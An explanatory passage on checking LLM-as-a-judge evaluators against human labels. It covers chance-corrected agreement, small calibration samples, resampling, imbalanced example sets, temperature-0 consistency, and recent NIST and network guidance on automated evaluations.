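For comparing judges with experts, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* suggests why. The 14 models it tested recognised more than 96 percent of correct feedback on faulty student programs but caught less than 25 percent of incorrect feedback. Suppose 90 percent of outputs are correct, and a judge accepts 96 percent of those and rejects 25 percent of the incorrect ones. The judge agrees with people 89 percent of the time, while a rule that accepts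 everything agrees 90 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.25 for the judge and 0 for the rule. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 points.

Google also suggests that agreement between different models can help teams notice when evaluation quality drops, without immediate human review. A sudden disagreement is a useful warning, but different judges often make the same mistakes, so continued agreement is only weak evidence that quality hasn't dropped.

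Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-labelled examples, a target such as 85 percent agreement, and a log of changes to the prompt, followed by a final test on 20 new examples. These samples are too small to measure agreement precisely. A judge that agrees with people on 34 of 40 examples meets the target, but its true agreement rate could be from about 71 to 93 percent. If it agrees on 17 of the 20 examples in the final test, the range is about 64 to 95 percent.

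The guide also recommends repeatedly resampling the labelled examples to see how much the agreement rate varies. This measures uncertainty from the small sample, but it can't show how the judge handles kinds of cases missing from the examples. The final test is better evidence because the developer has not adjusted the prompt to fit it.

In the guide's suggested example set, failures outnumber passes two to one, which helps developers find mistakes in the rubric. An operator should not use such a set directly to correct an average, because the correction needs a random sample or weights that restore the real proportions. The guide also states that a judge is fully consistent at a temperature of 0. The repeated runs in *Pinned and Still Unstable* contradict this, so developers should still test for consistency, as the guide also advises.

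Government bodies have begun to publish guidance. The American standards institute NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it was seeking comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft about automated benchmark tests of language models. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* on automated evaluations. The network notes that language models often grade these evaluations, and its advice covers designing an evaluation, writing its code, tracking the results and finding errors. Both documents concern tests of whole models. An operator whose judge picks one of four answers for each user also needs human labels for the three rejected answers, at least on a sample of requests, to find out how often the judge rejected a better one.
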